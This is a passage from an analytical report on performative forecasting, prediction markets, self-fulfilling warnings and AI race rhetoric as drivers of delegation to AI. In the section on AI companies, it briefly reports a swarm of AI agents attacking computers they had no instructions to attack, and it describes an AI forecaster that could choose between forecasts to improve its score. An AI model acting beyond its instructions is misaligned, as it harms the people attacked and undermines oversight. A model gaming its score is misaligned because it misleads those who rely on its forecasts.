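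By most accounts, the mechanism had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years. Markets could still have been calm, because interest rates reflected how likely investors thought an attack was, not whether one could succeed. If investors saw a 0.1 per cent chance of a 10 per cent devaluation each month, the extra interest would be only 0.12 per cent a year. The calm would also be consistent with bad news arriving late in the summer. In either case, watching prices would have given a few weeks' notice of a danger that had existed for much longer.

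### Why a price cannot give the date of a jump

Suppose everybody knew that a share would fall from 100 to 50 on June 1. Nobody would pay 100 on May 31, so the fall would come that day instead. But then nobody would pay 100 on May 30 either, and so on back to the day people first learned of the coming fall. A price jumps when the news arrives and may not move at all on the day of the event.

In a currency attack, this selling also brings the event forward, because it uses up the government's reserves. With delegation to AI, by contrast, shares in a translation agency can collapse today even though its clients will take three years to switch, and this delay could make prices useful as early indicators of slow transitions.

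If investors know the risk of a sudden fall in a share's price but not its date, the price does not show that the fall is getting closer. A share with a 2 per cent chance each month of losing half its value has to earn an extra 1 per cent a month to compensate investors, and that extra return stays the same until the fall. Bond prices can be more informative when the change is in economic growth. If everybody were certain that a boom would start in 15 years, loans for the years before it would carry 2 per cent interest and loans for the years after it 31 per cent. Today's bond prices would reveal the boom's date without bringing it forward, because long-term bonds would already be cheap enough to leave no easy profit.

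### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents roughly means a 30 per cent chance. Unlike a share, a contract can be about the exact event one wants to forecast. Just before the American presidential election of 2024, prices on the largest prediction markets implied about a 60 per cent chance that Donald Trump would win, while the best-known polling models estimated nearly even odds. Trump won, but a single result cannot show which estimate was better. Checking a market's accuracy takes many comparable events. If the prices are accurate, about 20 of 100 unrelated events priced at 20 cents should happen, give or take 4. There are enough elections and sports matches for this check, but too few cases of industries switching to AI.

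Contracts on unlikely events in the distant future can also stay overpriced. Suppose a contract on something ten years away costs 10 cents, and a trader is sure the event will not happen. The trader can buy the opposite contract for 90 cents and receive $1 in ten years. At the early December yield of 5.07 per cent, the same 90 cents in a government bond would grow to about $1.48. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, nobody has a reason to correct the price.

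Obscure questions also attract little money, which makes them easy to manipulate. If people offer 10,000 contracts at prices spread evenly between 10 and 30 cents, anyone can push the price to 30 cents by buying them all for $2,000. If the event's true chance is 10 per cent, the buyer would lose only $1,000 on average. A software company that wanted its customers' switch to AI to look inevitable might consider that cheap advertising. Other traders could profit by selling until the price fell back, but only if they noticed and thought it worth the trouble.

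Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up money because its users don't bet, though Andrews and Farboodi expect it to react more slowly than financial markets for that reason. They describe four of its questions about AI and growth:

| Question | Participants by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| When will the first general AI system appear? | over 1,900 |
| Will AI reach human-level intelligence before 2040? | more than for the first question |
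| How long will it take to get from weak general AI to superintelligence? | 344 |
| When will world output first grow by more than 30 per cent in a year? | 144 |

Forecasts on the second question have stayed above 95 per cent since autumn 2023, so good news can hardly raise them further. All four questions are about capability or growth, and none is about how much work people will hand over.

A more useful question would be what share of American firms will report using AI in the Census Bureau's survey a year from now. The answer would come soon enough to keep traders interested, but the Bureau would have to keep the survey's wording the same. A second question could be what other forecasters will predict three months from now. This would come closer to measuring people's beliefs about other people's beliefs, which a self-fulfilling switch depends on.

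### When officials act on the price

A price may stop being informative once officials respond to it. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford made this point in 1997 about central banks that set policy by inflation forecasts. They showed that in some cases no price is consistent with what the officials will do.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if most firms in an industry delegate a certain task by 2030, and a regulator promises to intervene if the price reaches 60 cents. The chance is 80 per cent without intervention, and intervention would halve it. If traders expect the regulator to act, the contract is worth 40 cents, but at that price the regulator does nothing. If they expect no action, it is worth 80 cents, and the regulator acts. The price can settle only at about 60 cents, with traders unsure what the regulator will do. It would also settle there if the chance without intervention were 65 or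 95 per cent, so the regulator could no longer infer that chance from the price.

Bond and colleagues analyse a similar problem with a company's shares. Suppose a board will replace a bad chief executive, which adds 20 to the share price, whenever the shares would otherwise be worth less than 50. A price of 60 could mean a sound company worth 60, or a badly run one worth 40 whose board is about to act. The board can tell which if its own estimate of the company's value is always off by less than 10. Officials therefore need good information of their own to learn from a market. If their information is only moderately good, they may misread the price and intervene too often or too rarely, and if it is poor, they cannot carry out the policy they want.

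Bond and colleagues suggest one remedy, a second market on whether the officials will act. In the delegation example, a price of 50 cents in that market would mean that traders see an even chance of intervention. This chance of intervention would reduce the danger by a quarter on average, so a price of 60 cents on the first contract would imply an underlying chance of 80 per cent.

Officials could also promise to rely less on prices. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, show that this is sometimes best because it protects the information in prices. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) explain how that information can disappear. An investor who learns of a problem can normally profit by selling, but if the authorities are likely to fix it, the asset may recover and selling is less profitable. Informed investors then trade less when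 their warning would be most useful.

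## Warnings that change what they predict

Officials who respond to a market price can change the event it forecasts, and readers of a published warning can do the same. If a report warns that AI will soon take over most contract review, professional bodies may tighten their rules and prevent it, or law firms may rush to adopt AI and bring it about. Either way, the outcome is a poor test of whether the warning was sound.

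### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating warnings

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described an invented bank that was solvent until its depositors heard a rumour that it was insolvent and ruined it by withdrawing their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. A footnote describes the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Most writers now call such a prediction self-defeating.

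The belief does not have to start out false. In the delegation example at c = 0.541, a forecast of either 5 or 89 per cent adoption can come true. Merton also noticed that a prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. An observer who saw 89 per cent adoption could not tell whether the forecaster had understood the industry or had persuaded people in it to adopt.

### Can a published forecast still be correct?

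In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would always invalidate itself, because people would act on it. Two papers answered him in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Both showed that at least one forecast remains correct after publication if the outcome changes continuously, without jumps, as the published forecast changes.

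Suppose an industry has an 80 per cent chance of a crisis if nobody publishes a warning. People take precautions in proportion to the published forecast *f*, so that the chance becomes

R(f) = 80 − 0.6f.

If a forecaster published the original 80 per cent, the resulting precautions would cut the chance to 32 per cent, making the forecast wrong. A published forecast of 50 per cent would be right, because the precautions it prompts would reduce the chance to exactly 50 per cent.

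Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the general result with a drawing. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A curve running from the left edge to the right edge shows the outcome each forecast causes. If the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. It meets the diagonal at a fixed point, which is a forecast equal to the outcome it causes.

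Finding this forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would have to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If people in the example reacted half as strongly as expected, the chance of crisis after a published forecast of 50 per cent would be 65 per cent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

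There can also be several correct forecasts, as in the delegation example, and then a forecaster with a large enough audience can choose between outcomes. The usual scoring rules give it a reason to choose the more certain outcome, because they reward a correct forecast of 95 per cent more than a correct forecast of 50 per cent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes training methods that would stop an AI forecaster from choosing between correct forecasts to improve its score. The forecast it settled on would then depend on accidents such as its starting point.

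### When people act at a threshold

Officials may treat a published forecast like the contract price in the prediction-market example. They would do nothing until it reached 60 per cent, and then halve the danger. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Published chance of a crisis | Actual chance if people respond gradually | Actual chance if officials act at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
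| 20 per cent | 68 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 44 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 32 per cent | 40 per cent |

With the jump, no published number is correct. The pencil has left the paper at 60 and crossed the diagonal in the air.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they studied what happens when developers keep refitting a model to data its own predictions produced. In the gradual case above, a forecaster who always published the latest actual chance would go from 80 to 32, 61, 44 and 54 per cent, and eventually settle at 50. With the jump, the forecasts would alternate between 80 and 40 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges if the response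 is weak and smooth enough and the measure of error is well behaved.

Thresholds are common in medicine and education, so researchers later looked for a way around them. One is to randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 59 or 61 per cent, crises follow 80 per cent of the lower forecasts and 40 per cent of the higher ones, or 60 per cent overall. The forecasts are right on average, although each is wrong once published. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always achieve a rigorous version of this average accuracy, however abruptly people respond. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

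Learning the right mixture also takes repeated attempts. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to greatly reduce the number of models a developer has to try out on the public, but it is aimed at large platforms that can change their models a few dozen times a year. Someone warning about an industry that may tip only once can't make repeated attempts.

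A more practical solution is to publish two numbers, 80 per cent if officials do nothing and 40 per cent if they intervene. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such conditional forecasts can stay correct after publication. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures for different levels of emissions. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it names. If the warning also frightens customers away, the forecaster has to allow for that. Since officials either intervene or don't, events can test only one of the two numbers.

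### How a public warning can start a run

Depositors who privately worry about a bank may leave their money there until a public warning tells them what everyone else has heard.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, measured how much extra influence this gives to public news. People in their model want to be close to the truth and also close to what others do. Let *w* be the importance of matching others, *p* the precision of a public announcement and *q* the precision of each person's private information. The weight of the announcement in people's decisions is then

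p/(p + q(1 − w)).

If the two sources are equally precise and only the truth matters, the weight on the announcement is one half. At w = 0.8 it is 0.83, so a mistake in the announcement shifts everybody's behaviour by 83 per cent of its size instead of 50. This overreaction is rational, because each person correctly expects others to rely on the announcement.

Morris and Shin conclude that better public information can leave people worse off. Their equations imply that this happens only if private information is more than eight times as precise as public information. In a reply, *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, Lars Svensson argued that official information is rarely so much worse than what people know privately. His argument is a good defence of publishing economic statistics, but a weaker defence of publishing warnings about banks. In the model, acting alike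 does not harm the group, but in a bank run it forces the bank to sell assets at a loss, so even an accurate warning can do damage.

On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter to regulators expressing concern that IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, might fail. Over the next 11 days, depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion of the bank's roughly $19 billion in deposits, and regulators closed it on July 11. IndyMac's supervisor blamed the letter, while Schumer pointed to the supervisor's years of lax oversight. The Treasury Department's inspector general later concluded that the run had affected the timing of the failure but that unsound lending was the underlying cause.

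IndyMac's shares had already lost most of their value by June, so investors knew much of what the letter contained. This suggests that the publicity mattered more than the information, though many depositors don't follow share prices and may have learned of the danger from the news. In either case, the warning made a weak bank fail sooner, which is a smaller effect than that of Merton's rumour, which brought down a sound bank.

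### Responses that weaken the signal

People can also respond to a danger in ways that make its early signs harder to see. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems* (2016), by Chris Bauch and colleagues, modelled old-growth forests in Oregon and public opinion about protecting them. In the model, people value the forest more as it shrinks, and more of them support conservation. This feedback could weaken the early-warning signal before a sudden change. The signal was also ambiguous, because it could precede either a lasting shift towards conservation or the collapse of both the forest and support for protecting it. In some cases, people relaxed whenever the forest seemed safe and acted only when it was in danger, which kept the forest close to collapse indefinitely.

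The delegation example shows how a response can hide a shrinking margin. Suppose that at c = 0.439 a professional body pushes adoption back towards its stable level of 15 per cent whenever it drifts. This closes a further 0.24 of the gap each year, but the body cannot shift adoption by more than one percentage point a year.

| | Recovery rate | Quarterly autocorrelation | Adoption at which delegation takes over |
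|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.541, no response | 0.36 a year | 0.91 | 63 per cent |
| c = 0.439, no response | 0.12 a year | 0.97 | 29 per cent |
| c = 0.439, limited response | 0.36 a year | 0.91 | 35 per cent |

The body's efforts make the industry safer, since adoption now has to reach 35 per cent instead of 29. But they restore the safety margin only slightly, although they restore the statistics completely. An observer would see the same recovery rate as in the first row, where the margin is almost three times as wide.

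### Why successful prevention looks unnecessary

The phrase "prevention paradox" has two meanings. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced it in 1981 to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each participant. Rose estimated that if men lowered their cholesterol by a tenth throughout adult life, about one in 50 would avoid a heart attack before age 55. The other 49 would change their diet for decades and perhaps gain nothing. Using an alert to ask every firm to keep some staff trained in a task raises the same difficulty, because most of the firms would never need those staff.

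In its popular sense, the prevention paradox is that successful prevention looks unnecessary because the feared harm never arrives. This distorts the record of any warning system that people act on. Suppose 100 warnings go out, and crises would follow 50 of them if nobody acted. If action averts 60 per cent of those crises, only 20 happen.

| | Crises without action | Crises after action | Measured accuracy of the warnings |
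|---|---|---|---|
| Good warnings, effective action | 50 | 20 | 20 per cent |
| Poor warnings, useless action | 20 | 20 | 20 per cent |

Acting on the good warnings has reduced their measured accuracy from 50 to 20 per cent, so their record now looks the same as that of poor warnings that achieved nothing. A developer who refitted a model to this record would also give the warning signs less weight.

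The argument is easy to abuse, since anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim to have prevented it. Two famous cases in which a predicted disaster didn't happen show how other evidence can help us judge whether the warning prevented it.

### The year-2000 problem and the swine flu campaign

Many twentieth-century computers stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, by the Commerce Department's estimate, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But the fault was real. Software at a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages, and the laboratory wrongly told more than 150 pregnant women that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired test system and watch what happened, which is about as close as anyone can come to seeing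 what would happen if no one acted.

Italy, Russia and other countries that spent far less on Y2K repairs also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that many organisations could have waited and repaired faults as they appeared. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the late starters depended less on computers and could install corrected software that others had already paid for. The repairs probably did prevent serious trouble in banks, hospitals and power companies, while much of the checking of less important systems was a waste.

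The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a clearer case of a predicted disaster that would not have happened even without prevention. After a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because about one in 100,000 recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder. No epidemic came, and the vaccine cannot explain why, because most Americans were still unvaccinated and countries that had vaccinated nobody had no epidemic either.

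Even so, the warning may have been reasonable. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, found that experts had generally considered a pandemic possible but unlikely. One winter without a pandemic cannot refute such a forecast. Their stronger criticism was that officials had decided to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time, when they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

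### How to judge an alert

The most useful record is made before anybody acts. It should give the chance of a crisis without action, the expected effect of each available response, and a date by which the crisis should have happened. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests a baseline forecast of this kind for what would happen if nobody used the prediction system.

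Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a University of Exeter paper on climate tipping points, explain that the date matters because nobody can show that a forecast of tipping at some unspecified time is wrong. They also require test cases in which nothing tipped, and they prefer a score called informedness to simple accuracy. Informedness is the share of crises that a system warned of, plus the share of quiet cases in which it gave no warning, minus 1.

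Suppose the good warning system above also stayed silent in 400 other cases, 25 of which ended in a crisis. If nobody acted on its warnings, it would be right in 425 of the 500 cases, the same number as a system that never gave a warning. Informedness distinguishes the two, with a score of 0.55 for the good system and 0 for the one that never warns. But if people act on the warnings and avert 30 crises, the good system's informedness falls to 0.27, even though its warnings are as good as before.

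Estimating the effect of action requires a comparison with places that did not act, preferably chosen at random. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems for struggling pupils can reduce absence and course failure. But in Wisconsin, which scored pupils' risk of dropping out from 2012 to 2023, nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). If a pupil with a high risk score graduated, the records could not show whether the score had been wrong or a teacher had helped.

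The last step is to count the costs of both errors. If *C* is the cost of acting on a warning and *H* is the harm from a crisis, acting on the good warnings is worthwhile when 0.5 × 0.6 × *H* is greater than *C*, which means the harm must be more than about 3.3 times the cost. A system with a measured accuracy of 20 per cent can easily meet this condition. Du Plessis and colleagues note that people should take an action with no cost without waiting for a warning. They also stress that a warning has to arrive early enough for people to reach a decision and for the action to take effect.

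### Alerts about delegation to AI

The responses of medical students, tax-advice firms and executives show that forecasts about AI can change people's plans. But these responses do not show whether an alert about a whole industry would slow delegation or speed it up, and no one knows how often such an alert would be wrong.

In the delegation example, the same alert can be harmless at one time and dangerous at another. Suppose the alert is that 90 per cent of firms will soon delegate. Some firms keep believing it, while the rest watch the current count. At *c* = 0.541, about 17 per cent of firms would have to believe the alert before the low-adoption state disappeared. At *c* = 0.439, close to the fold, just over 1 per cent would be enough. An accurate warning system would issue its alerts mostly near the fold. But if the alert also led professional bodies to require checks that raised *c*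 back to 0.541, the low-adoption state would again survive until about 17 per cent of firms believed the alert.

The wording of an alert could influence which of these effects is stronger, especially if it describes adoption as a race. A conditional alert, such as "most firms will delegate this work by 2030 unless the profession requires human review", at least gives readers an alternative to joining in.

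A trial could measure the net effect, but sending private alerts to randomly chosen firms would miss an important part of it, because a firm that receives one does not know that its competitors have read the same thing. Researchers would need to randomise whole professions or regions, publish the alert in some, and follow adoption in all of them for several years.

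## Race and inevitability messages as causes of faster delegation

Companies and politicians often warn that a rival is about to win the AI race, or insist that AI will take over no matter what anyone does. Either message could speed up delegation. They affect different decisions, though people sometimes use them only to justify what they would have done anyway.

### When a message changes a choice

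"Others are about to win" raises the expected cost of waiting. Suppose a firm can delegate some work now or wait a year for better tools. Starting now earns it *G* during the year but leads to mistakes that cost *M*, which the better tools would avoid. If a rival moves during that year, a firm that waited also loses *L*, the business it could have kept by moving now. If the chance of this is *p*, the firm should delegate now when

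G + pL > M.

In the table, *M* is 30 and the message raises *p* from 20 to 60 per cent.

| Firm's situation | G | L | G + pL before | G + pL after | What the message changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is close | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 | The firm delegates instead of waiting |
| Delegating pays anyway | 35 | 50 | 45 | 65 | Nothing: it delegates either way |
| A rival can take little | 10 | 15 | 13 | 19 | Nothing: it waits either way |

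A firm that earns 35 from an early start has a dominant incentive to delegate, meaning that delegating is best whatever its rival does, so it needs no message to persuade it. If the rival would take the customers in any case, *L* is zero and a firm has no reason to hurry, so telling it that it has already lost may slow it down.

The message that "this will happen whatever we do" lowers the expected value of resisting. Suppose a professional body could campaign for a rule that requires human review. The campaign would cost 10, and the rule would be worth 200 to the body's members. If the campaign would raise the chance of the rule by 20 percentage points, its expected value is 40. If the message convinces the body that the increase would be only 2 points, the expected value falls to 4 and the body gives up. If the message lowers the estimate only to 10 points, the expected value is 20 and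 the campaign is still worthwhile. An individual member who could raise the chance by only a hundredth of a point had no financial reason to campaign even before the message.

Calling a change inevitable also doesn't settle when or how it will happen. Suppose the campaign were certain to fail in the end but delayed the change by three years. If each year of delay were worth 8 to the members, they would gain 24, which is still more than they would put into the campaign.

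AI companies often combine the inevitability and race messages by saying that somebody will build the technology, so it had better be them. The two messages are consistent as long as the only doubt is who will win the race. Either message can change beliefs within a day, so adoption records need not show any slowing down before a transition.

### Is race language dangerous if the rivalry is real?

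Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that either an actual AI race or mere talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. A government that thinks it is behind may skip tests, and its rival may then take the haste as a threat and hurry too.

One could object that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh largely grant this, noting that companies were already competing for a limited number of researchers and that China had announced its ambition to lead. If *p* and *L* really are high, changing the vocabulary will not make waiting any safer.

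But people disagree about how high the stakes are. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, points out that China's main AI plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The heads of several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but the plan aims to spread AI through the country's industries, so a race to delegate to AI may be more real than a race to build AGI.

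Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If so, the United States would lose less ground to China by waiting than is usually assumed when the two countries' progress is treated as independent.

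### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957, just after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, the CIA expected it to have 100 such missiles by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had reduced its forecast for the end of that year to 36. The Soviet Union had deployed two, or four according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union in those years.

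The Air Force, which wanted missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who wanted to be president, both had reasons to encourage the mistake. So did the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed it. Along with this propaganda, a misreading of the estimates contributed to the error. Analysts had estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and others treated the figure as the number it would build. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* still calls the estimates reasonable, although wrong.

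The belief helped Kennedy's campaign, though nobody can know whether it decided such a close election. It probably also made the American arsenal larger, although it did not start the missile programme, which was under way before 1957. Weapons and Warfare describes a 1967 speech in which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said the United States had built so many missiles because it was unsure what the Soviet Union would do with its capacity to build more. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information.

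Yet correcting the mistake changed little. By late 1961 the administration knew that the United States was ahead, and Kennedy's adviser Carl Kaysen argued that the planned force was too big, but "with limited effect", according to Weapons and Warfare. Either the buildup had never depended on the false belief, or the belief had led to plans and contracts that continued after it was corrected. McNamara's account suggests some of both, because the administration still feared what the Soviet Union might build later, even after learning that it had built very little so far.

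### What experiments have tested

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, reports the best-known experiment on race messages, a survey of 2,000 American adults. All respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and others that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The call to stay ahead made little difference, but the warning about war lowered average agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 per cent. Because the comparison group had also read about an arms race, the experiment could not measure the effect of the race idea itself.

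More recent experiments have tested messages about risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it and no less worried about present harms. The evidence that worry leads to support for regulation is weaker. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who see AI as a high risk. Its experiment varied the features of proposed rules, not the messages people read, so it cannot show that making people see AI as riskier would increase their support.

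Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether people use AI more, or oppose it less, after being told it is inevitable. Researchers could adapt the design of *Would I regret being different?* (2025). Its participants imagined being new at a consulting firm, seeing what colleagues or a superior did, and then having to choose between asking a senior analyst and using an AI tool. In a new version, researchers could tell some participants that every consultant will soon use such a tool, and record which option participants choose.

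Polls suggest that the race message has spread widely but has not persuaded most voters. In June 2026, Americans were three times as likely to think China was ahead in AI as to think the United States was, according to the Pew Research Center, although many were unsure. Their president says the United States leads. The Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats consider American leadership important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters, when made to choose in April, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Poll answers have no direct consequences for respondents, and voters might choose differently after some visible Chinese success.

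### Governments that tie safeguards to China

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI. President Trump, asked about it the next day, replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). By November Trump was open to safeguards that would not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he rejected global regulation, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

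Those remarks make China a condition for accepting safeguards, but they do not prove that fear of China produced the policy. Transformer reports that the Biden administration cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, to support requests ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. Since people cite the threat from China to support opposite policies, that threat is unlikely to determine which policy is chosen.

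The message also has a mixed record of stopping laws. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

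Talk of inevitability may have had more effect on which options politicians consider. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which company representatives often described AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal took up the idea and argued that a pause was unfeasible, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He still supported regulation, and proposed licences for developers of powerful models.

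Most of this concerns building AI, which affects delegation only indirectly, by making tools better and cheaper. Military purchases link race messages to delegation more directly. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large contracts. But AI also improved greatly in those years, which would have raised demand even without the warnings.

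### Companies that warn and build

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) sets out the organisers' more specific charges, including that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage and that in February it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally.

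According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the argument for dropping these promises was that a company that paused alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter objects that looser promises speed up development, which gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

When asked about its critics, Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. According to Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), this is meant to work through recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice. They give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that being in the lead also accelerates the field, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks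 authoritarian states must not get there first. He proposes legal speed limits on self-improvement instead.

Nate Soares, a signatory who writes as So8res, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who builds a dangerous technology more safely than others would, because they "can't stop the train", must do everything possible to change that situation. Soares does not claim to know whether building it is wrong. The argument suggests that if rivalry is Anthropic's reason for moving so fast, rather than an excuse, the company should support binding limits that also apply to its rivals, even when they cost it money. Amodei's proposals count in Anthropic's favour, and the organisers' charge that it lobbied to weaken safety bills counts against it. Its actions when a strict bill is close to passing will be better evidence than either.

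### Have warnings slowed anything down?

Warnings have changed some conduct. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and a White House accord later promoted similar steps across the industry. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call for slower progress. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, complaining that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei, however, attributes the change of mind to faster progress and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had no instructions to attack, so events may have had more influence than arguments.

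California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Public concern gives politicians a reason to go further. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and only 21 per cent supported them, though electricity bills may explain much of the opposition.

None of these measures stops a law firm or a hospital from handing work to AI, and rules that make AI look safer could encourage it. The share of American firms using AI kept rising as the warnings became more prominent. It might have risen faster without them, but there is no comparison group to test this. Investors were not put off either, and they can take a warning that AI is dangerously powerful as a sign that it is powerful. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks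 to humanity", and Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

### Cause or excuse?

I think AI companies use race and inevitability messages mostly as an excuse for building AI at all, since the profits they expect would be reason enough. Rivalry probably does affect how cautious they can be, as the abandoned promises to pause suggest, but much of that rivalry is real and would remain if everybody stopped talking about it. The messages add to the pressure only where they make rivals seem closer, or restraint more hopeless, than they are.

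An excuse may still change somebody else's decision. Suppose a rule would cost a company 100, and talk of China lowers the chance of the rule from 50 to 30 per cent. The talk saves the company an expected 20, even if nobody there believes it. These messages are therefore most likely to affect government decisions, especially those about cooperating with a rival whose plans the government cannot see.

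Ordinary firms are harder to judge. An accounting practice gains nothing from beating China, but it may well respond if a salesperson says its competitors have already switched. Software suppliers could easily measure that response by including the claim in a random half of their sales emails and comparing sign-up rates.

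## Gaming indicators that trigger regulation

A government can make a rule that applies automatically once a figure reaches a limit, instead of trying to persuade companies with warnings. Suppose a law requires extra checks at any firm where AI makes 60 per cent or more of a certain kind of decision. Firms that want to avoid the checks have a reason to keep the figure below 60 per cent, and they know better than any regulator how to do it.

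### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about the money supply, whose relation to incomes and interest rates had looked dependable until officials tried to use it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

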